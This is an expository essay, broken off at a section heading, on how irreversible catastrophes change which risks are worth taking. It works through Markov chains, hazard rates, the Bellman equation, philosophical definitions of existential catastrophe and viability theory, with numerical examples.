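# Irreversible catastrophes and how they change the risks worth taking

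## States, transitions and catastrophes that cannot be undone

An irreversible catastrophe is an event that leaves a person, a system or a civilisation permanently in a bad condition. Death is the everyday example. For a civilisation, the usual candidates are human extinction, a collapse without recovery and a tyranny that never ends. The literature on existential risk covers losses of that size, roughly those that destroy a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Mathematicians, economists and physicians have worked for much longer on smaller versions, such as a gambler's bankruptcy or a patient's death on the operating table. Whether a loss allows a second attempt changes how much risk is worth taking.

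Much of this work uses a model that lists the possible situations and the probability of moving from each to the others. Mathematicians call it a Markov chain, or a Markov decision process if someone can choose between actions.

### States and transitions

A state is a description of where a person, system or civilisation stands at a given time, full enough to settle the odds of what comes next. Sonnenberg and Beck (1993), in *Markov Models in Medical Decision Making*, describe a patient with an artificial heart valve who takes blood thinners and is always in one of three states: Well, Disabled or Dead. The model divides time into equal steps, such as a year. A transition probability is the chance of going from one state to another within a single step, for instance the chance that a bleed disables a Well patient this year. Such models are still routine in medicine. Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and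 colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment*, report that about a fifth of the 83 documents in a recent review of methods mention them.

In *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov*, Ismam applies the actuary's model of health, sickness and death to humanity instead of a patient. Death becomes a set of separate endings, including an asteroid impact, nuclear war and an engineered pandemic. Sickness becomes what Ismam calls an elevated state, such as a world three degrees warmer, which could make a nuclear war more likely but is not itself an ending.

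An important assumption here is that the odds of the next step depend only on the present state, not on how it was reached. Any history that matters must therefore be part of the state's description. Sonnenberg and Beck give the example of two people who both feel well, one with gallstones and one whose gallbladder has been removed, who need two different "well" states. Ismam doubts that such history matters much for existential risks. That seems too quick, since a society rebuilding after a collapse could lack the easily mined coal that the first industrial societies had. The model can account for this difference in the same way, with separate states for societies industrializing for the first time and those rebuilding.

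### Absorbing states, holes and points of no return

An absorbing state is one that can't be left once entered, so the probability of staying in it is 1. The standard classroom example, in LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, is a drunk man who wanders left or right at random along a street with his home at one end and a bar at the other. He stays at whichever he reaches first. If he starts one corner from home and three from the bar, he has a three in four chance of ending up at home.

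He stays at whichever end of the street he reaches, even though only one is where he ought to be, so calling a state "absorbing" doesn't mean it is good or bad. For a civilisation, the obvious example is extinction. In the exchange around *The lethal reality hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a highly competent single world power also counts as "somewhat" of an absorbing state, which could be good or bad depending on the power.

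A hole is a set of low-value states with no way out. It is a set rather than a single state because things can still change inside it. A patient with advanced dementia passes from one stage to the next without returning to health, and a permanent tyranny may pass from one ruler to another. "Hole" is a metaphor, and the technical terms include "ruin", "trap" and "absorbing failure state".

The point of no return is the boundary beyond which no available action can prevent the irreversible state, even if nothing bad has happened yet. A light aircraft over the ocean with too little fuel to reach any runway has crossed it, though the engine is still running. For a species, the counterpart would be a living population that has lost the ability to reproduce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes that condition from completed extinction and adds that concluding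 one will lead to the other requires explicit biological and technological assumptions. A technology that restored fertility, for example, would move the boundary.

Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies a formal model in which an agent's position is a single number and catastrophe occurs at zero. In what Chen calls the decline case, the agent has two options. The safe one loses 16 points every time. The risky one wins 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, an average loss of 18. Because both options lose points on average, the agent is certain to reach zero from any starting position under any policy, and better choices can only delay it. Even an agent with 10,000 points is already past the point of no return, though its current position doesn't show this.

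### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance per period of entering a state one cannot leave, given that one has not entered it yet. Suppose the heart patient has a constant 5% yearly risk of a fatal bleed. The average wait is then 1/0.05, or 20 years. The 5% applies only to a patient who is still alive. Measured from the start, the chance of dying of a bleed in the tenth year is only about 3%, because the patient must first survive nine years. Sonnenberg and Beck warn against shortcuts with the average. If an analyst assumes the fatal bleed happens at year 20, a patient whom other illnesses would have killed sooner can end up living longer because of the bleed.

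For humanity, Ismam derives a yearly hazard from the estimates in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in thirty over a century, which is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.034% a year. One reader of the post objected that Ord's figures already account for uncertainty about the rate. This is a good objection because, if nobody knows whether the true hazard is high or low, each century survived is some evidence that it is low, so compounding the average rate forever overstates the danger.

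The hazard rate need not be constant either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth under transformative AI, includes a case in which the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that steady exponential growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. In another case, the hazard levels off at a ceiling. Both are assumptions rather than measurements. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models civilisations that collapse and recover, lists asteroid deflection, pandemic preparedness, AI safety research and nuclear risk reduction as policies that can lower its "existential hazard rate".

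### How bad, how permanent, and what comes after

Three things about a state can each vary without the others: how bad it is now, how hard it is to leave, and what can still follow from it. Discussions of catastrophe tend to conflate them.

A broken leg is dreadful, but it mends. A war could kill a large part of humanity and still leave enough people, seed and knowledge to rebuild. Conversely, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent disempowerment that could occur amid material prosperity, in which people lose all meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and every realistic means of regaining it. Some permanent states are simply good, and the eradication of smallpox is very nearly one of them.

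Being hard to leave is also different from having poor prospects, though this difference is easier to miss. Intensive care is an easy state to leave, since most patients do so within days or weeks, but a patient's prospects depend on whether they leave by recovering or by dying.

### Continuation value and the Bellman equation

A state's continuation value is the expected value of everything that comes after it, as opposed to what the state yields now. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards), similarly distinguishes reward, which is immediate, from value, which is the total reward expected from a state onwards. A state with a low reward can have a high value if good states regularly follow it.

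In words, the value of a state is what it yields now plus the average value of the states that may come next, each weighted by its chance. In symbols:

V(s) = r(s) + β Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

Here r(s) is the yield of state s this period, P(s′ | s) is the chance of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over every state s′ that could come next, including s itself. The factor β is a discount: at 0.95, a unit of value next year counts for 0.95 of a unit today, and at 1 there is no discounting. Everything after r(s) is the continuation value. If there is a choice of actions, yields and chances depend on the action a, and one takes the best:

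V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation. The mathematician Richard Bellman based it on a principle he thought intuitive: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. A rule that gives the right action in each state is therefore enough, and nobody has to compare every possible life plan from start to finish.

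Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) includes an early example with an irreversible loss. There are two gold mines and one delicate machine. Each use of the machine in a mine either extracts a fixed share of the gold there or wrecks the machine "beyond repair". The best policy is to use the machine in the mine with the higher ratio of expected gold from the next use to the chance of wrecking the machine. If the next use would yield 10 units in the first mine with a 10% risk of wreckage, or 20 units in the second with a 30% risk, the expected hauls are 9 and 14 units. But the ratios are 90 and about 47, so the machine should go to the first mine. Bellman adds that this rule fails in more complicated problems, though the equation behind it still holds.

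*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies the same recursion to a whole civilisation. The yield of a period is the number of people times their average wellbeing. After each period, the present era of science either continues, with some risk of a civilisation-killing event, or gives way to another era with its own value. The value after a civilisation-killing event is zero, though the argument only requires it to be very small compared with the alternatives.

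Sonnenberg and Beck point out that Dead must be worth zero per year, because the patient spends infinitely many years there and any other number would add up to infinity. Without discounting or a time limit, a permanent state that is worse than nothing, such as a tyranny full of suffering, has a value of minus infinity, and the arithmetic no longer works.

### A worked example

This example uses three states with invented numbers. Sound yields 1 a year, Damaged yields 0.5 and the Hole yields 0. For a person, these could be health, serious illness and death; for a civilisation, they could be a flourishing world, a world after a great disaster, and extinction. *Development of a web-based tool* uses a similar layout in its model for judging European programmes on healthy ageing, where people move between baseline health, deteriorated health and death. The yearly chances of moving between Sound,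 Damaged and the Hole are as follows.

| From | to Sound | to Damaged | to Hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Damaged | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Hole | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There are no choices to make yet, and no discounting. The Bellman equation gives one line for each state that one can leave:

V(Sound) = 1 + 0.95 V(Sound) + 0.05 V(Damaged)

V(Damaged) = 0.5 + 0.20 V(Sound) + 0.70 V(Damaged) + 0.10 × 0

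Collecting terms in the first line gives V(Sound) = 20 + V(Damaged). The 20 is the total yield from an average of 20 years in Sound, at 1 a year, before the fall into Damaged. Substituting for V(Sound) in the second line gives 0.1 V(Damaged) = 4.5, so Damaged is worth 45 and Sound is worth 65.

The standard theory of absorbing chains provides a check because it also gives the expected number of years in each state. From Sound, the expected time before the Hole is 60 years in Sound and 10 in Damaged, which gives 60 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 65. From Damaged, it is 40 years in Sound and 10 in Damaged, which gives 40 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 45.

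A fall from Sound to Damaged loses 0.5 in the first year and 20 in total. The other 19.5 is lost continuation value, so judging the disaster by its first year would understate the loss by a factor of forty. Discounting narrows this gap. With β at 0.95, the value of Sound is about 15.2 and that of Damaged about 10.1, so the total loss is roughly ten times the first-year loss.

If the yearly chance of recovery rises from 20% to 30%, and the chance of staying Damaged falls by the same ten points, the values without discounting become 85 for Sound and 65 for Damaged. Sound gains as much as Damaged does, although nothing about a Sound year has changed, because everyone in Sound will eventually become Damaged and then need to recover. A fall from Sound into Damaged still loses 20, but a fall from Damaged into the Hole now loses 65 instead of 45, because Damaged is worth more.

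Better recovery raises the expected time from Sound to the Hole from 70 years to 90, but the system still falls in eventually. LibreTexts gives the general proof that if an absorbing state can be reached from every other state, and the transition probabilities never change, absorption is certain. There could be a real chance of never falling into the Hole only if the hazard shrank over time.

### What the landscape picture gets wrong

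The common picture of these problems as a landscape, with good states as hills, bad ones as valleys and irreversible catastrophes as holes, leaves out the chance of recovery. Height shows only a state's present value, which is 1 for Sound, 0.5 for Damaged and 0 for the Hole. These heights stay the same whether the yearly chance of recovery is 30%, 20% or zero, but Damaged is worth 65 in the first case, 45 in the second and 5 in the third. A landscape also suggests that anyone who has walked down a slope can walk back up, but in these problems a return may be impossible.

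If height on the map stood for V, climbing would be sound advice, but drawing that map requires solving the Bellman equation first. Sutton and Barto write that we should seek the states of highest value, not highest reward, and that value is much harder to estimate.

Suppose someone in Damaged, with the original 20% chance of recovery, can move to another state, the ledge, which yields more per year (0.8). The ledge also has a lower yearly risk of a fall into the Hole, 5%, which is half the risk in Damaged. But because it has no path back to Sound, the ledge is worth only 16 (0.8 a year for an expected 20 years), compared with 45 for Damaged.

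## When a catastrophe counts as existential

In the worked example, falling from Sound into Damaged destroyed 20 of 65 units of value, and falling from Damaged into the Hole destroyed the rest. Philosophers who write about humanity's future call a loss "existential" if it is large and lasting enough, but they have disagreed for two decades about what qualifies. The dispute is partly just about words, and partly about whether these catastrophes are special because nobody can undo them or simply because they destroy so much.

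### Bostrom's definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover or at least cope. Car theft and fatal car crashes are both personal risks, but the first is endurable and the second is terminal. A life sentence or a permanent brain injury also counts as terminal, because it irreversibly takes away most of the life a person hoped for. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole, meaning it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

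Whether a catastrophe counts as existential depends heavily on whether humanity could recover from it. Bostrom classes even a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as endurable for humanity, though terminal for many of its victims, because humanity could eventually recover. A risk can count as existential even if the catastrophe is physically impossible. When the first atomic bomb was tested, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. That was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not be sure.

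In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded the second half of the definition as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also divided existential risks into four classes, which differ in how firmly they rule out recovery. He based the classes on technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

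Human extinction before technological maturity is the clearest example of an absorbing state. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years or so, however, which could give another intelligent species time to evolve. Bostrom still counts extinction as an existential catastrophe because such a species might never appear, or might lack the qualities we have reason to value.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It might collapse and not recover, level off, or collapse and recover in an endless cycle. "Permanent" describes the society's whole history, because a stagnant society may look at any given moment as if it could still advance. Bostrom doubts that such a cycle could continue forever. Its cause would have to destroy civilisation every time without ever killing everyone, and no generation could learn to prevent it. The more cycles there are, the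 more likely humanity is to leave the cycle, either by reaching maturity or through a final collapse.

A flawed realisation occurs when humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". By "irremediably" Bostrom means that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw, even if fixing it might be possible. One example is a rich world where machines without conscious experience have replaced people, so nobody enjoys the wealth. In another, civilisation is excellent at first but already bound to degenerate, perhaps because humanity has split into factions that can never reunite.

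Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently, for instance to hostile aliens. Bostrom thinks this is unlikely, partly because colonies on many planets would survive a disaster on any one of them. The eventual heat death of the universe does not count if humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential by then.

The criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, but those for flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a judgement about what is valuable, which later became contentious.

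### A slight chance of escape

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth with no possibility of escape. After thousands of years, a supervolcano kills everyone. Most of the damage came with the takeover, and Bostrom's definition counts the takeover as the existential catastrophe. If the term meant only extinction, it would apply to the eruption instead.

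Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change one detail, giving humanity a slight chance of escaping. If humanity does escape, the loss of potential was not permanent, so it would be odd to have called the takeover an existential catastrophe. But it would also be odd not to call it one, since we have the same reasons to prevent it as when escape was impossible. They conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that wipes out a large share of expected value.

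Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of ever escaping is 1%. The takeover then reduces expected value from 100 to 1. If escape later becomes impossible, expected value falls from 1 to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe because most of the remaining value is lost. The takeover eliminates 99 times as much value, so we can infer the proportion of value lost from the label, but very little about the amount.

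If humanity does escape, expected value jumps from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they use "existential hope" for the chance of one. The origin of life on Earth was probably an example. A catastrophe can be possible when a eucatastrophe is not. If a good outcome is already almost certain, losing it would be a catastrophe, but securing it would add too little expected value to be a eucatastrophe.

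Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, returned to defining existential risks by potential, as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He explicitly excludes new dark ages, terrible though they would be. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he adds that the destruction may be only nearly complete, with some remote chance of recovery, so the regime with a slight chance of escape also counts under this definition.

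### From extinction to expected value

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines possible definitions, beginning with extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can count as an existential catastrophe. The biological species also doesn't matter in itself. If our descendants evolved into something else, or moved to other planets and flourished there, that need not be terrible. The best version of the definition is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, though this still leaves out permanent tyranny.

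Another option is to call an event an existential catastrophe if it does in fact cause the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But then nobody living through a takeover could be sure whether it was one, because the regime might turn out to be short-lived. Helping a stranger across the road would also count as an existential catastrophe if the delay changed which people were later born and one of them founded a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves rejects the solution of counting only harm within the event itself, because most of the harm done by extinction or permanent tyranny lies in the long future that follows. In the terms used earlier, nearly all of the loss is continuation value.

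Greaves therefore turns to expected value and makes Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition precise. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α ( E[V, p] − E[V, p_X] )

V is the value of a whole course of history, and p gives the probability of each course on the evidence available before the event. The expected value E[V, p] is the average of V weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities become p_C if we suppose that C happens, and p_X if we suppose X, the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the expected value lost through C, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost through X. The threshold α is the fraction of the extinction loss that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

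In the earlier example with Sound and Damaged, if the Hole is extinction and worth 0, a fall from Sound into Damaged loses 20 of Sound's 65, or 31%. That is not existential whether the threshold α is 50% or 90%. If the 20% yearly chance of recovery becomes an added chance of staying in Damaged, Damaged is worth 5 and Sound 25. The fall still loses 20, but that is now 80% of Sound's value, so it counts as existential if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

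### Discovering a catastrophe

The inequality depends on what it means to "suppose that C happens", and Greaves uses a case called Secret Lock-in to show why this is difficult. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. Humanity might later discover the truth. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only reveals that it was.

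Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future is worth 100 if the regime is overthrown and 0 if it is permanent. Before the discovery, people's evidence supports a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, so the expected value of the future is 90.

One way to suppose that the discovery happens is to condition on it, which means updating the probabilities as one would on learning of it. If the chance of permanence rises to 95%, expected value falls from 90 to 5. With this apparent loss of about 94%, the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even at the stricter threshold.

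Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means asking what would be different if the discovery were made, while holding fixed everything the discovery doesn't cause. Finding evidence of permanence doesn't make a regime permanent. The 10% of probability on permanent regimes therefore moves to histories where the regime is permanent and people find out. The other 90% moves to histories where people find the same evidence but it is misleading. The discovery therefore leaves expected value at 90.

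A third method compares objective chances before and after an event, regardless of anyone's evidence. The chance of recovery fell to almost zero when the regime secured its hold, whether or not anyone knew, and the discovery doesn't lower it further. But it is hard to say which chances these are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has always had a chance of 1, and no event changes that. The chances would have to belong to a coarser description of the world, like the one President Kennedy used when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". There are many such descriptions, from chemistry to political science, and it is unclear which one we should use.

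Greaves finds that complication unhelpful and mildly prefers evidence with imaging. But if everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent tyranny began that year, then supposing it in 2023 changes no probabilities, so the tyranny seems not to count as a catastrophe. The natural answer is to use the probabilities from before it began.

The choice between conditioning and imaging can affect spending decisions. A patient who cancels a biopsy is less likely to learn that she has cancer but no less likely to have it. Greaves thinks conditioning would not lead to bad spending decisions, because making bad news less likely also means giving up the chance of good news. That seems right for someone who adds up expected value. Someone who counted the number of catastrophes prevented could still make bad spending decisions using conditioning, but would avoid this mistake using imaging.

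### What "potential" could mean

The remaining candidate is the loss of potential, as in Bostrom and Ord, and Greaves considers three ways to read it.

Potential might mean the value of the best future still possible. By that definition, it may never fall, even after extinction, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly. More realistically, a regime with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves the best possible future as good as it was before.

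Potential might instead be expected value, in which case the definition is the one already given.

Humanity's potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. Greaves rejects this definition, since many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophic precisely because we don't expect humanity to act well. A tyranny, for example, could end tomorrow if everyone, including the dictators, did their best.

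The "max" in the Bellman equation assumes that the best available action is taken in every state, so the value of a tyranny depends on whose actions are available. That value may be almost nothing if the subjects are the ones choosing, but high if humanity is treated as a single agent. The point of no return also depends on who is choosing, so a claim that humanity has passed it should specify who could have acted.

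### Is irreversibility part of the definition?

The inequality does not require the loss to be permanent. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, in this century, creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them all their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as it would be from extinction. To exclude such cases, Greaves's final definition requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She concedes that the case is unrealistic and presents permanence as a way to focus on the dangers people actually worry about.

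One workable reading of "permanent" is that the future must look much worse from every later date, not just from the date of the event. The sadist's crime fails this test because it leaves the expected value of everything after 2200 unchanged. The regime with a 1% chance of ever ending passes because, as of the takeover, every later period has lost almost all its expected value.

A long dark age is a more realistic test. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. If we model this as a yearly extinction risk of one in a million, a collapse that produces nothing of value for 10,000 years and then ends in full recovery loses about 1% of expected value, far below any threshold for an existential catastrophe. Even a delay of several million years is "brief" on the cosmic timescales that interest Bostrom.

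But if the yearly risk of extinction is one in 10,000, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving until the dark age ends, and the expected loss is 63%. With a threshold of 50%, the dark age is then an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. It still isn't a permanent loss, because if humanity survives it, its prospects are as good as before. But the expected loss comes from the 63% chance that humanity goes extinct before the dark age ends, and extinction is irreversible.

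Discounting has an even stronger effect. With β at 0.95, a single century that yields nothing eliminates more than 99% of all future value, so one very bad century would count as existential. Bostrom avoids this by assuming that a life is worth the same whenever it occurs. Anyone who discounts at ordinary economic rates would need either a different definition or a requirement that the loss be permanent.

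A dictatorship with a 1% chance of ending each year is far less serious than the regime with a 1% chance of ever ending. It lasts 100 years on average, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 23,000. If humanity can expect a million years, the dictatorship would take up about a hundredth of one percent of that time on average. It would be horrific for everyone who lived under it, but not existential under any of these definitions.

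Suppose instead that the regime keeps improving its surveillance, so that its chance of ending is 1% in the first year, 0.5% in the second, 0.25% in the third, and so on. The chance that it ever ends is then only about 2%, and the takeover is an existential catastrophe. The chance of escape in the first year is the same as under the steady 1% dictatorship, so whether the takeover is existential depends on whether that chance persists.

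A catastrophe therefore doesn't have to be strictly irreversible to count as existential, since a regime with a 2% chance of ever ending qualifies. Irreversibility isn't sufficient either, because the dodo's extinction is irreversible but removed only a tiny part of the value of humanity's future. Irreversibility is better understood as the usual reason so much expected value is lost. Outside of invented cases like the sadist's, it is hard for humanity to lose most of a very long future without entering a state it can't leave, or running a high risk of doing so.

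### Catastrophe and recovery as separate probabilities

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki split the risk of a permanent outcome into parts that researchers can study separately. They wrote about AI, but the arithmetic applies to any cause:

p_existential = p_cat × (1 − Q) + p_other

Here p_cat is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Q is the chance that, given such a catastrophe, humanity avoids three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse, and the loss of all meaningful influence over its own future. The last term, p_other, is the chance of reaching one of those endpoints without such a catastrophe, for example if people gradually hand decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back. An analyst who leaves out p_other assumes it is zero.

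Q requires humanity to avoid all three endpoints. Survivors might rebuild their cities and still live under a permanent tyranny. If the chance of avoiding each endpoint is 90%, the chance of avoiding all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how much the dangers overlap. Multiplying the three figures gives 73%, which is right only if the endpoints are independent, and they probably share causes.

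Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that Q can get worse while the world gets safer. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe from which humanity would recover, a 2% chance of one from which it would not, and a 1% chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe. Then p_cat is 12%, the chance of non-recovery after a catastrophe is 2/12, or about 17%, and the total risk is 3%. If a safety programme prevents four-fifths of the recoverable catastrophes and a quarter of the others, their chances fall to 2% and 1.5%. The chance of non-recovery after a catastrophe rises to 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, even though the total risk falls to 2.5%.

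The programme has mostly prevented the milder disasters, so the ones that remain are worse on average, even though nothing has made recovery from any given disaster harder. In the same way, a hospital that starts treating mild cases at home will see a higher death rate on its wards. A fall in Q is therefore not evidence that a policy has failed, and the figure to compare is the product p_cat × (1 − Q).

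The endpoints in this formula are actual outcomes, as in the definition that judges by results. A takeover with a 1% chance of escape is not itself an endpoint, but it adds to the total in proportion to its 99% chance of being permanent. Evidence of permanence is also hard to find. If survivors have not rebuilt after 500 years, that shows recovery is slow, but showing that it is impossible would require explaining what prevents it.

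### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that "potential" brings in contested values. They note that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that soon killed everyone. Many people would find that absurd. Ord's definition is worded more neutrally, but he treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a loss of humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp ask why someone who mainly values virtue, freedom or equality should agree.

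Cremer and Kemp also think Ord's plan is circular. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then work out what its potential is, in a period he calls the Long Reflection. They object that we can't tell what threatens our potential until we know what it is. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction and that almost nobody wants to live in a nuclear winter. They expect disagreement about other cases, and think a neutral-sounding definition can hide it. They give Bostrom some credit for stating his values openly, which lets readers reject them.

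Expected-value definitions allow any theory of value, which answers the charge that the definition itself favours one philosophy. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" means whatever we care about. Someone who cares most about technological expansion can assign the billion-year plateau a very low V and count it as a catastrophe, while someone who cares most about equality and sustainability can assign it a high V and not count it as one. The disagreement is now about V, though, and an author can still hide it by leaving V unstated.

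The reply is also slightly too strong. Greaves's inequality compares events with extinction, so it works only if extinction would be very bad. Some people believe human extinction would be an improvement because of what humans do to other animals. For them, the right side of the inequality is negative, so even an event that changes nothing would count as an existential catastrophe, since zero is greater than a negative number. Greaves acknowledges that people with such views would need a different basis for comparison.

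Cremer and Kemp also complain that nobody has said how large a loss must be, or how likely it is to be permanent, before it counts as existential. Greaves's formula accounts for the size of the loss through α, but she deliberately leaves α's value vague because the concept is vague. This will not satisfy anyone who wants two analysts to reach the same answer from the same facts.

Cremer and Kemp would study extinction separately from the ethics of different futures, and would have researchers say which risks are threatening on a broad range of values and which only on some. Researchers could do this by testing the inequality with several versions of V and reporting which events satisfy it under each. A permanent global tyranny would probably satisfy it under most versions, and a technological plateau under far fewer.

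## Sorting states by what can still be reached from them

Expected-value definitions of catastrophe need a value for every possible future. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin and others have developed since the late 1970s, needs only a division of states into acceptable and unacceptable and a description of how the system can move. One can then work out from which states someone can remain within the acceptable set for ever, and from which they can still return to it.

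### Kernels and basins

According to Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, the theory started in 1976 as a translation into symbols of the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*:

x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)) and x(t) ∈ K

Here x(t) is the state at time t, and x′(t) is the direction and speed of its movement. F(x) contains every movement possible from x, including those that someone can choose. The constraint set K contains the acceptable states.

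The viability kernel of a set of states K is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K forever, though other actions may lead out of K. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) defines the capture basin of a target as the set of states from which the system can reach the target in finite time.

Suppose a rowing boat is on a river above a waterfall. At d kilometres above the fall, the current runs at 6 − d km/h, and the rower can row at up to 4 km/h. At 2 km the current matches the rower's top speed, so the rower can only hold the boat still. Anyone who starts higher can row away from the fall. A boat that starts at 1.9 km drifts downstream, very slowly at first, and goes over the fall after about three hours of hard rowing. If K is the river above the fall, its viability kernel is everything from 2 km upwards. The capture basin of a landing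 stage at 5 km is the same except that it excludes the 2 km point, because a rower there can stay in place for ever but never reach the landing stage.

A rule that only forbids going over the fall in the next minute would not save the boat at 1.9 km. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out more generally that a controller that only avoids failure at each step may succeed for a while and then reach a point where failure is unavoidable.

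### A profitable fishery outside the kernel

Béné, Doyen and Gabay (2000), in *A viability analysis for a bio-economic model*, apply the theory to fishing. The stock x grows by itself and shrinks with the catch:

x′ = r x (1 − x/l) − q e x

A small stock grows at rate r, the sea can hold at most l fish, and there are e boats, each of which catches a share q of the stock per year. The constraint is that the fishery must never make a loss. The fleet can change only gradually, because owners need time to buy or scrap boats.

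In an invented example, the sea holds up to 1,000 tonnes of fish, r is 40% and q is 1%. A tonne sells for $1,000, a boat costs $2,000 a year to run, and the harbour has fixed costs of $40,000 a year. The fleet can grow or shrink by at most two boats a year. With 400 tonnes in the sea, 50 boats catch fish at a rate of 200 tonnes a year and make a profit of $60,000, but the stock replaces only 96 tonnes a year. This state is profitable but outside the viability kernel, because the fishery makes a loss after about a year and a half even if the owners immediately start scrapping boats as fast as they can.

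The edge of the kernel is the last point at which cutting the fleet as fast as possible still prevents a loss. A harbour with room for only 25 boats would have no such edge, because with these numbers a fleet that small can always stay profitable if it starts out profitable.

Béné and colleagues also measure how bad a breach is by its time of crisis, the shortest total time the system can spend outside the constraints. With 50 boats, the stock falls to about 165 tonnes in the ninth year before it recovers, and the fishery loses money for more than a decade. The time of crisis is long but finite if the species can survive at 165 tonnes, and infinite if it dies out below 200 tonnes.

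Whether leaving the viability kernel means passing the point of no return therefore depends on K. It does if K contains everything outside the hole, but if K contains only profitable states, leaving the kernel just means that a loss has become inevitable.

### From shelter to trench

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, add a distinction between default dynamics (what a system does if left alone) and management options (what people can make it do). They picture humanity in a boat that floats with the current unless someone rows. Sunny water represents desirable states, and dark water represents the rest. They sort states by what rowing can still achieve.

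| Region | Desirable now? | What management can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes | The system stays desirable without any |
| Glade | Yes | Reach a shelter without leaving the desirable region |
| Lake | Yes | Stay desirable by continued effort, or reach a shelter by way of undesirable states |
| Backwater | Yes | Stay desirable by continued effort, but never reach a shelter |
| Eddy | In parts | Return to the desirable region again and again, but never stay |
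| Abyss | In parts | At most delay the trench |
| Trench | No | Never reach the desirable region again |

The trench is the set of bad states that nobody can escape. The abyss surrounds it and contains the states from which nobody can avoid the trench, so its outer edge is the point of no return. Part of the abyss may be "sunny", meaning that conditions there are still good. Heitzig and colleagues also want their regions to withstand small disturbances. A rower holding a boat exactly 2 km above the waterfall is therefore in the abyss, because the slightest wave would be enough to lose the boat.

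The upstream is the set of all states from which management can reach a shelter. It includes every shelter, glade and lake, as well as bad states from which a shelter can still be reached. It is the capture basin of the shelters, and its members are exactly the recoverable states. The downstream includes backwaters and the states that lead only to backwaters. Nobody can get from the downstream to the upstream, from an eddy to the downstream, or out of an abyss.

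A move can therefore be irreversible without ending in a bad state. Heitzig and colleagues' example of a backwater is a "machine world" in which humanity controls nature in every detail. Life there could stay good indefinitely, but the machines must never stop because the ecosystem has changed too much to sustain itself.

### Classifying a model step by step

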